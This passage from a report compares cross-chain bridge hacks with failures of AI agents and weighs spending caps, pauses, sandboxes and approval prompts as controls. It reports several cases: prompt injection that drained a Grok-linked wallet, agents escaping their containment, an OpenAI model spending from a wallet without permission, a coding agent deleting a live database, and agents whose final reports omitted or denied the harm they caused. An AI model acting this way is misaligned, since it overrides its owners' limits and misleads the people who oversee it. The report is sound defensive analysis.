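Finally, the attacker must not be able to remove the limit or the stop. At ioTube, the thief had a key that could replace the contract's code, including any limit written into it. Ahmadvand and colleagues acknowledge that a limit prevents less loss if one key can lift it or if it doesn't cover every way funds can leave. They also had two reviewers check 22 hacks using only the postmortems, and the reviewers agreed with the model's outcome in 20. Their agreement supports the way the team encoded the hacks but can't show that the controls would have worked as well in practice.

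### Limits and pauses in real attacks

KelpDAO's bridge had a pause but no effective limit on withdrawals. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that the team paused its contracts at 18:21 UTC, 46 minutes after the attacker's first transaction took $292 million. The attacker tried again at 18:26 and 18:28, and both attempts failed. Both carried the same forged message, for 40,000 rsETH worth roughly $100 million, so the pause prevented one loss of that size, not two.

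A rate limit would have capped the loss but not necessarily prevented it, because an attacker who could deceive the verifier might have sent smaller forged messages instead. Guy Young, a contributor to the token issuer Ethena, went further and argued that a limit would have prevented the loss. Ethena allows transfers of $10 million an hour for each verifier, according to BeInCrypto's *BitGo, Polygon Among Industry Giants Pushing Rate Limits*. If that allowance refilled steadily, the most an attacker could have taken during a 46-minute response would be about $18 million, far less than the $292 million lost.

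Ethena also limits new tokens to $10 million per block. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so that limit alone would allow $3 billion an hour. It could stop one enormous mint but would give defenders little time to respond to a series of smaller ones.

Ronin's 2024 incident shows a similar weakness, since a cap on each transaction doesn't limit the total if someone can make another withdrawal. Rekt News' *Ronin Network* reports that the bridge held over $850 million, that the $12 million withdrawn was the most a single transaction could take, and that the team paused the bridge after 40 minutes. *Smiley face hacker*, by Hong Kong's computer emergency centre (HKCERT), credits the cap with preventing a theft of "potentially astronomical figures". But it probably mattered at least as much that the people who took the money were willing to return it.

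The November 2025 attack on Balancer, a decentralised exchange, offers the clearest comparison between pools with and without a working emergency stop. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, report that Balancer's developers had designed the power to pause its pools to expire, so that users would eventually not have to trust anyone with it. The team could not stop the theft from older pools, where the power had expired, but it could still pause newer ones and did so after a security company detected the attack. Elem and Talmon recommend letting pause powers expire only after specific security milestones, such as formal verification.

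After the same attack, the Sonic blockchain froze the suspected thief's addresses within two hours. The freeze blocked direct transfers but not transfers the thief had authorised by signature, and the thief got away with 78.5% of the funds.

Elem and Talmon also looked for patterns across 52 interventions with good records, mostly at blockchain services other than bridges.

| Who could act | Cases | Time to contain the incident | Containment success |
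|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes (median) | 38.0% |
| An appointed council | 9 | About 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| A community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Votes did not contain attacks better than key holders did. The five cases include Ethereum's reversal of a theft in 2016 and others in which someone had frozen the money before the vote, so they mostly measure recovery. The times also start at the first credible alert, so they would leave out the six days before anyone noticed the Ronin theft, which Δ includes. The sample may not be typical, because the researchers selected cases with good records.

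### The cost of stopping honest users

An emergency stop affects everyone who uses the system. When validators halted BNB Smart Chain during the 2022 theft, they also halted every unrelated application on it. The theft from KelpDAO led to a freeze at Aave, a lending service where the thief had deposited most of the stolen rsETH and borrowed ether against it.

By the next day, Aave had frozen its rsETH markets. A day later, it also froze wrapped ether on five blockchains, although the thief had used only two of them. According to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026), the frozen markets held more than $6.7 billion, and most of the affected users had never dealt with rsETH. Four days after the theft, five of the six affected markets remained frozen. Even before the freeze, the thief's borrowing had left some depositors unable to withdraw. BlockSec argues that the freeze was the only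 way to cap the damage.

Narrower stops cause less disruption, although the power to act on a single account can also be alarming. In Elem and Talmon's sample, freezing particular accounts or functions contained losses about as well as stopping a whole service or chain, with average success of 43.5% and 40.4% respectively.

Three days after the KelpDAO theft, Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency powers over the rollup to move 30,766 of the thief's ether, worth about $71 million, without the thief's key. It did this by briefly changing a contract. The council's statement, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), says only a further governance action can release the ether. BlockSec thinks this was the right decision but points out that the same mechanism could move anyone's assets on Arbitrum, and that only governance norms prevent this.

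Releasing the money took another vote. In *[Constitutional] AIP*, one delegate who voted in favour described the situation as legally uncertain, and another asked for a standing policy on frozen funds. The honest users who were owed the money had to wait.

Elem and Talmon summarise the trade-off in a formula for a system's expected cost. For each kind of attack, they multiply the response time by the damage per unit of time, add the disruption from using the emergency power, and multiply the result by the attack's probability. They then add these figures together, along with the cost of having the power at all. They say designers can't measure some of these quantities with much confidence. The formula also assumes that damage grows steadily, which fits Nomad's hours of copycat withdrawals better than KelpDAO's single transaction. A rate limit makes this assumption more realistic by turning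 a sudden loss into a gradual one.

US stock markets have had a similar mechanism, called circuit breakers, since the 1987 crash. They now halt trading when an index falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (2026) adapts the idea to a trading service that relies on a bridge. When messages from another chain arrive late, the system tightens withdrawal limits and values bridged assets more cautiously instead of shutting down. In a replay of 547 days of past data, this reduced the worst bridge-induced insolvency by 73%. Because the system responds to delays, it might not react to a forged message that arrived on time.

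### Spending caps, sandboxes and network limits for agents

The formula for bridges also applies directly to an agent's payments, although Ahmadvand and colleagues don't apply it to agents. Suppose an agent can spend $200 at first, its allowance refills by $50 a day, and its owner checks the account once a week. If the agent were misled, it could lose at most $200 + 7 × $50, or $550, before the owner noticed. The bank or payment service should enforce the cap so that the agent can't raise it. The cap must also cover every card and account the agent can use.

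For other kinds of harm, the NSA advises organisations that use MCP to run each tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can use only the files, services and computing resources it has been given. It also recommends denying servers access to files and internal networks they don't need, and sending outgoing connections through a proxy that permits only listed addresses.

If the calendar assistant could connect only to its mail and calendar services, an injected instruction to upload files to a stranger's website would fail. An instruction to email the files would still work, because the assistant needs the mail service to do its job. A sandbox can also allow more than the task requires. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked without leaving their permitted workspace.

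There is much less evidence for these controls in agents than in bridges. The NSA offers advice but no measurements, and the other agent studies in this section rely mainly on interviews, user reports and reviews of existing designs. None of them uses data on real losses to estimate how much a spending cap or a sandbox would have saved. This would be harder to do for agents, because a blockchain publicly records the amount and time of every theft, while most agent incidents leave only private logs, if any.

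### Why leaked data has no allowance

A money limit is easy to state because money adds up. Ten thefts of $100,000 cost about as much as one theft of $1 million, so a single allowance can cover them all. Information has no comparable unit. A limit on megabytes would block a million lines of public code, which may be worth nothing to a thief, but allow a 12-character password that could give access to an entire company.

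Counting messages has the same weakness. A cap of 20 emails a day would limit spam, but an agent could still disclose a patient's diagnosis or accuse a colleague of fraud in a single email. Volume limits still help when the harm depends on quantity. In the Drift theft, for example, a limit on exports could have reduced how many customer records the attackers copied.

Stopping the agent also helps less with leaked data than with stolen money. Arbitrum could freeze some of KelpDAO's ether because the thief's holdings existed on a ledger that the council could change. Once someone has copied a document, deleting the original or the agent's message doesn't remove the copy. In the formula, a stop protects only what hasn't left yet, which for a secret may be nothing. The more useful limits are therefore on what data the agent can read and where it can send that data.

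Tighter controls are reasonable for actions that are harder to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Software blocks the most dangerous actions, permits low-risk ones, and refers the rest to a person for approval. Editing a file that has a backup might need no approval, whereas sending it to a stranger would. Sorting actions is difficult because the same mail tool can send a lunch invitation or a customer list.

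### When people stop reading the prompts

Asking a person to approve an action works only if that person examines the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, automatic approval let the action through without a prompt. Some users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't explain the action well enough. For example, a prompt might show a short command to run a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files. A few reports involved both problems. Users chose what to report, so these figures don't show how often approval fails.

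The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. Even a careful reader may lack the facts needed to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that those facts may not be in the action itself, as with a prompt that says only "post a comment on GitHub".

A sandbox can reduce approval prompts by letting software approve whatever stays inside its boundary. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and the approach depends on someone setting the boundary correctly.

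Software can also judge each action and ask the user only about risky ones. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security* found no products that did this. By August, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described coding agents in use that combined users' rules with automated review. It also cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems, given deliberately ambiguous requests, missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

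Refusing a prompt is also much weaker than pausing a bridge, which can block every withdrawal at once. A refusal blocks only one action, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents then try to find another way. To stop an agent completely, its owner has to halt the program and revoke its credentials. Even then, a payment or message that a service has already accepted may go through.

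## How far the comparison holds

The case for learning about agents from bridges is an argument by analogy:

1. Bridges and agents both act on reports about things they cannot observe directly.
2. Bridges keep failing in the same ways because they depend on those reports.
3. Agents depend on reports in much the same way, so they should fail for the same reasons.
4. The remedies that work for bridges should therefore also help agents.

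No published study seems to make this whole argument, but some authors make parts of it. Hu and Ruan define a cross-domain boundary as any point where a protocol imports an outside claim and changes its own state because of it. They use this idea to analyse bridges, rollups and oracles (services that report prices and other outside facts to contracts), but not agents. Zealynx, a blockchain security company, discusses agents in a blog post, but compares them with oracles rather than bridges. It argues that attackers no longer need to manipulate an oracle on the blockchain if a trading agent also reads market data and social media elsewhere.

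### Acting on reports

Bridges and tool-using agents both depend on reports. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes an agent's tool interface as an additional trust boundary because outside responses flow back into the model and influence what it does next.

Bridges and agents vary in how much they take on trust. A bridge that checks a validity proof takes much less on trust than one that relies on a single signer. An agent can often check information directly, for example by opening a file before changing it.

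An agent that checks before acting can still miss the danger, though. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined 164 test runs in which two models caused harm. In 64 of them, a tool had returned information that revealed the danger, but the agent acted without ever naming it. These agents had accurate reports but failed to understand what they meant. A bridge's contract doesn't have this problem, because it only applies fixed rules.

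### Why bridge failures recur

In 18 of the 29 posture failures in Ahmadvand and colleagues' data, attackers either gained enough signing power to approve a release or deceived the signers about an event. These 18 account for about 89% of the losses from posture failures, which gives some idea of how much the dependence on reports explains. The other 11 involved administrative keys or a website and could have happened to almost any service that holds money.

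The money that bridges hold is the other obvious explanation for attacks on them. A weak check on a bridge that holds $500 million attracts far more attackers than the same check on an empty bridge.

Hu and Ruan argue that the danger arises when a system relies on weak evidence to authorise something with serious consequences. They list 13 recurring failure modes, including replay, disagreements about finality, and supposedly independent price feeds that fail together. Several of these also affect oracles and rollups, which suggests that the failures come from accepting outside claims rather than from anything peculiar to bridges. But all these systems also handle valuable assets in public, so the list can't separate the effect of accepting outside claims from the effect of the money at stake.

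### Whether agents fail for the same reasons

Wang and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the comparison. They collected 253 public reports of agent incidents and found 72 in which an agent's own action caused real-world harm. Of those, 62 involved no attacker, and only two were prompt injections.

The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 incidents), and having unrestricted authority (21). In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, although nobody had sent it a false message. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work and the live site shared a database.

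Differences in what gets recorded make the contrast with bridges look sharper than it is. The bridge catalogues count only attacks and exploitable flaws, so they would leave out an honest operator's accident. Agent reports probably undercount attacks, because a missing database is obvious but a user may never notice that an agent has leaked a file. Researchers have demonstrated 89 of the catalogued attacks on real products, 76 of them prompt injections, so the attacks are possible even if few victims have reported them.

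The team rebuilt 96 incidents offline in 108 versions to test the causes named in the reports. Nearly every version had a matching control without the reported cause. Five models ran each version three times.

| Kind of incident | Versions | Runs that caused harm, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 48 | 20–31% |
| Attacker | 60 | 13–37% |
| Instructions hidden in outside text | 43 | 0–28% |
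| Authority that nobody had limited | 19 | 29–44% |
| Malicious or altered tools and packages | 13 | 49–73% |

The rows overlap. The rate never exceeded 3% in the controls for these groups. The team emphasises that incidents without an attacker caused more harm than hidden instructions did, and this held for all five models. But attacks as a whole caused about as much harm as accidents, and malicious or altered components caused the most. These components also most closely resemble a bridge whose trusted code has changed, although some of them do damage as soon as the agent calls them, whatever the model does next.

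A remedy familiar from bridges worked well in this group. A tool that changed after the user approved it caused harm in 15 of 16 runs when the software tied approval to the tool's name, but in none of 16 runs when the software tied approval to a hash of the tool's description and checked the hash at every call.

Another remedy, explaining the danger to the agent, has no bridge equivalent because a contract can't benefit from an explanation. After each tool result, the researchers added a note stating the danger and its consequence. On the incidents that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had repeated most often, this cut harm to one run in 40. A note of the same length that didn't mention the danger left harm at 83% or more for every model. The remedy works only if someone knows about the danger in time to write the note.

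The team later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer release of one of the five models, on 63 of the versions. It caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the original five models on the same versions.

### Four objections

Bridge messages have fixed formats, while agents interpret open language. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) calls this an architectural problem, because a model has no separate paths for data and control. The comparison holds better for an agent's output, which is much more regular than its input. An email can contain any text, but a payment request has an amount and a recipient, and ordinary code can check both.

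That reply is only partly right. In Wang and colleagues' tests, checks on tool calls, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps, reduced harm to 2–5% of runs. When the researchers reworked the attacks to get around the checks, harm rose to 10–43%. Tracking where the data came from held up better, with harm in at most two of 12 runs for any model. A fixed-format check therefore works only if the format captures what makes the action dangerous.

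A second difference is that blockchains keep a public record and most tools do not. A company can keep its own record, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends audit logs where appropriate. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, has to write these logs, because agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm.

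The comparison is harder to apply to records shared between companies. Zhu and colleagues propose using blockchains to record agents' identities, permissions and commitments in a form that different organisations can verify. They acknowledge that such a record can't show whether a tool call is safe. It would help an investigator establish who authorised a payment, but would do less to prevent a bad one.

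Bridges also hold a single pool of money, whereas agents cause many kinds of harm. Of the 72 real-world incidents, 32 involved lost data, 10 involved leaks, and another 10 involved agents escaping the environment meant to contain them. Lost data is similar to lost money because a backup limits the loss much as a withdrawal cap does, but the comparison is harder to apply to leaks.

Hu and Ruan suggest giving each imported claim a "security budget" that records the maximum value the claim can release, how final the evidence must be, which parties the system trusts, how much monitoring delay is acceptable, and what emergency action is available. They wrote this for blockchains, but most of it makes sense for an agent. An email that asks to change a supplier's bank account needs far more evidence behind it than one that proposes a meeting time. A leaked secret may have no meaningful maximum value,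 but the other four entries would still apply.

The last objection is that bridge losses are public, while many agent incidents go unreported or are reported with few details. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records after checking the sources. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error.

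Rebuilding incidents only partly solves this problem. The team reproduced 89% of its versions, but that figure includes runs with older or weaker models and versions it had revised after they failed. The five main models reproduced 57 of the 108 versions in the first round. Investigators can usually replay the exact transaction in a bridge theft, but with an agent they often have to guess which model it used and what it had read beforehand. Estimates of how often agents fail therefore deserve less confidence than the bridge totals, which are themselves uncertain.

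### Databases, browsers and operating systems

Security engineers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command where the program expects data. SQL injection is a better example than bridge failures of why mixing instructions with data is dangerous. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since prepared statements keep SQL commands separate from data.

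Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that the remedy may never carry over. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's explanation that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the NCSC advises designers to treat the model as "inherently confusable" and to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools.

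The NCSC prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy. The Record adds that the traditional fixes for confused deputies don't apply to language models. That claim seems too strong, since narrow permissions could have prevented the leak in the GitHub demonstration even with a confused model.

Browser isolation helps explain a different problem, in which an agent can misuse authority it already has without receiving a false report. A browser normally stops a page on one website from reading the user's data on another, even if the user is signed in to both. But an agent that operates the browser can read one page and then act on another with all the user's sign-ins.

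Wang and colleagues tested this by recreating an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals. The government began investigating the incident in September 2026. The models used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs and in none of 30 control runs. Giving the agent a separate browser profile without saved sign-ins is an obvious precaution. But this is one incident, and there is little other evidence on how well browser isolation works for agents.

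The most developed alternative is the operating system. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that making a single model more robust is useful but often insufficient, so researchers should examine the whole system. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, work out the comparison in detail:

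| In an agent | In an operating system |
|---|---|
| The language model | An untrusted user |
| The software that runs the agent | The kernel, which enforces the rules |
| Tools | System calls, which request protected operations |
| The context window | Memory |
| Saved files | Disk storage |

An operating system gives each running program its own memory, and programs exchange data only through explicit channels. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found no similar separation in any of them, since all four put trusted and untrusted text in one shared context. The researchers think a fix is feasible, for example by giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, but they conclude that some agent capabilities remain "insecure by design".

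The operating system comparison covers accidents much better than the bridge comparison does. A kernel stops a careless user from deleting protected files just as it stops a malicious one, so the comparison holds even though 62 of the 72 incidents had no attacker. Operating systems are probably the better general guide for most agents.

They are less helpful with false reports, because a kernel can look up a file's permissions directly, but an agent's software can't look up whether someone has taken over Dana's email account. Bridge failures are a much better guide to that problem, including how several approvers can fail together.

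### Agents that sign blockchain transactions

Some agents control cryptocurrency wallets, so untrusted text can lead directly to a blockchain transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) reviews 317 works on connecting agents to blockchains. Some agents only read data, some propose transactions for someone else to approve, and others sign transactions on their own.

The survey compares signing a transaction with asking an online service for the weather. A wrong forecast does little harm, and the agent can ask again. A blockchain transaction is final, anyone who holds the key can sign one, and other traders can see a pending transaction and profit by placing their own around it. *AI Agents in Cryptoland* (2025) likewise warns, based on its attacks on ElizaOS, that a manipulated agent can cause immediate and permanent loss.

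Two large losses show that tool-using agents can fail with or without an attacker. In May 2026, an attacker used an encoded message to get Grok, the chatbot on X, to pass a transfer instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion tokens worth about $150,000, according to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026). OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

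BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes the team behind Bankrbot as saying that whoever controls Grok's X account controls the wallet. The instruction came from that account, so a check on the sender would have passed, as it did at KelpDAO. The attacker had also sent the wallet a membership token that enabled it to make transfers. An outsider could therefore expand the agent's authority as well as misuse it, much as happened at Poly Network.

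The other loss was apparently a mistake. A stranger asked an agent called Lobstar Wilde for about $320, and the agent sent all of its roughly 52 million tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A cap on each payment would have limited both losses, whatever the reason for the payment.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the Grok transfer and a $441,000 transfer, probably Lobstar Wilde's, only with an old and much weaker model. They conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. But by their calculation, a version that causes no harm in 15 runs could still have a harm rate of up to about 20%, which is far too high for an agent that controls a wallet.

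A bridge's contract can pay the wrong person, but an agent can also take money on its own initiative to finish a task. In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model used a crypto wallet without permission to pay for testing an app. The tokens came from a test network and had little real value.

Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, built a guard for agents that sign transactions. It simulates each proposed transaction and checks the result against a policy. To close the gap between checking and acting, it signs each passing transaction together with minimum results, such as how much the wallet must receive. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if the actual results fall short.

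The basic limit on a transaction's unexplained loss is

loss ≤ 3% of the value sent + $25

An agent that trades away $10,000 of one asset may therefore lose at most $300 + $25, or $325, and must get at least $9,675 back. A separate budget limits total losses to $5,000 per session.

In a simulated market, the guard prevented 131 of 140 harmful scenarios and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate ones. Simulation alone missed all 50 harmful scenarios in which conditions changed between the check and the transaction, while the full guard let the attacker gain nothing in those scenarios. Each of the nine failures consisted of many small losses that were individually within the limit, and the budget kept their total below $4,800. Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so these rates don't predict how the guard would perform against real attackers.

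A language model that reviewed some of the same transactions prevented 58% of attacks whether or not it saw a simulation. The simulation helped the model recognise legitimate transactions but could also mislead it. In one attack, the owner of a trading contract replaced its code after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions without a simulation and all five with one, because the simulation showed the harmless earlier version.

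Ghosh also tested two live models with misleading content, including documentation that promoted a fake bridge. Both models ignored a false invoice but proposed depositing money in the fake bridge. The guard blocked the deposit, but it would have blocked a deposit to a real bridge too, since both take money and return nothing immediately. The protection therefore depends on the owner listing the genuine bridges correctly in advance.

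### Which failures recur

Price manipulation differs from an ordinary false report because the price may be real. Hu and Ruan describe attackers who crash an asset's price with large trades in a thin market, then force the sale of borrowers' collateral at a lending service before the service's price feed catches up with the drop. Checking a second source doesn't help if its price comes from the same distorted market. Hu and Ruan suggest that services lend less when a price is uncertain, and a trading agent could make smaller trades.

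Hijacked websites are a minor cause of bridge losses, partly because the bridge's contract never reads the website. When Celer's site was hijacked, it could take only what visitors approved. An agent may give that approval as a visitor, and it may also treat the page's text as an instruction. But the published tests mostly use fake sites and don't show how often agents lose money through real hijacked sites.

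In the table below, "closely" means that much the same check was missing in published agent cases and that a similar remedy applies. "Partly" means that the failure carries over only in some forms or only to some agents, and "weakly" means that the resemblance is of little practical use. The ratings are this report's own judgements, based on the published cases.

| Failure in bridges | Recurs in agents | Reason |
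|---|---|---|
| A genuine sender gives a false report | Closely | A trusted tool can return wrong information, and a truly independent source can expose it |
| Records disagree, or one request takes effect twice | Closely | Agents act on outdated facts and repeat payments, and a key for each intended payment prevents duplicates |
| Someone steals a privileged key | Closely | Stolen access tokens work for the thief, as in the Drift theft, and narrower permissions limit the damage |
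| An outsider misdirects a program that has authority | Closely | The GitHub demonstration resembles Poly Network, although open language makes the agent harder to fix |
| Trusted code or settings change | Closely | Tools can change after approval, and tying approval to the exact description stops some of these attacks |
| A faulty check accepts a forged message | Partly | The software around a model can have similar bugs, but most prompt injections need no forgery |
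| Someone manipulates a price | Partly | Trading agents can act on distorted prices, but most agents don't trade |
| Someone hijacks a website | Partly | An agent can take the place of the deceived visitor, but most evidence comes from fake sites in tests |
| Two programs apply the same rules differently | Weakly | An ambiguous request in English has no specification that shows which reading is correct |
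| A bridge issues tokens without enough backing | Weakly | Most agents don't manage a shared pool of assets that has to match users' claims |
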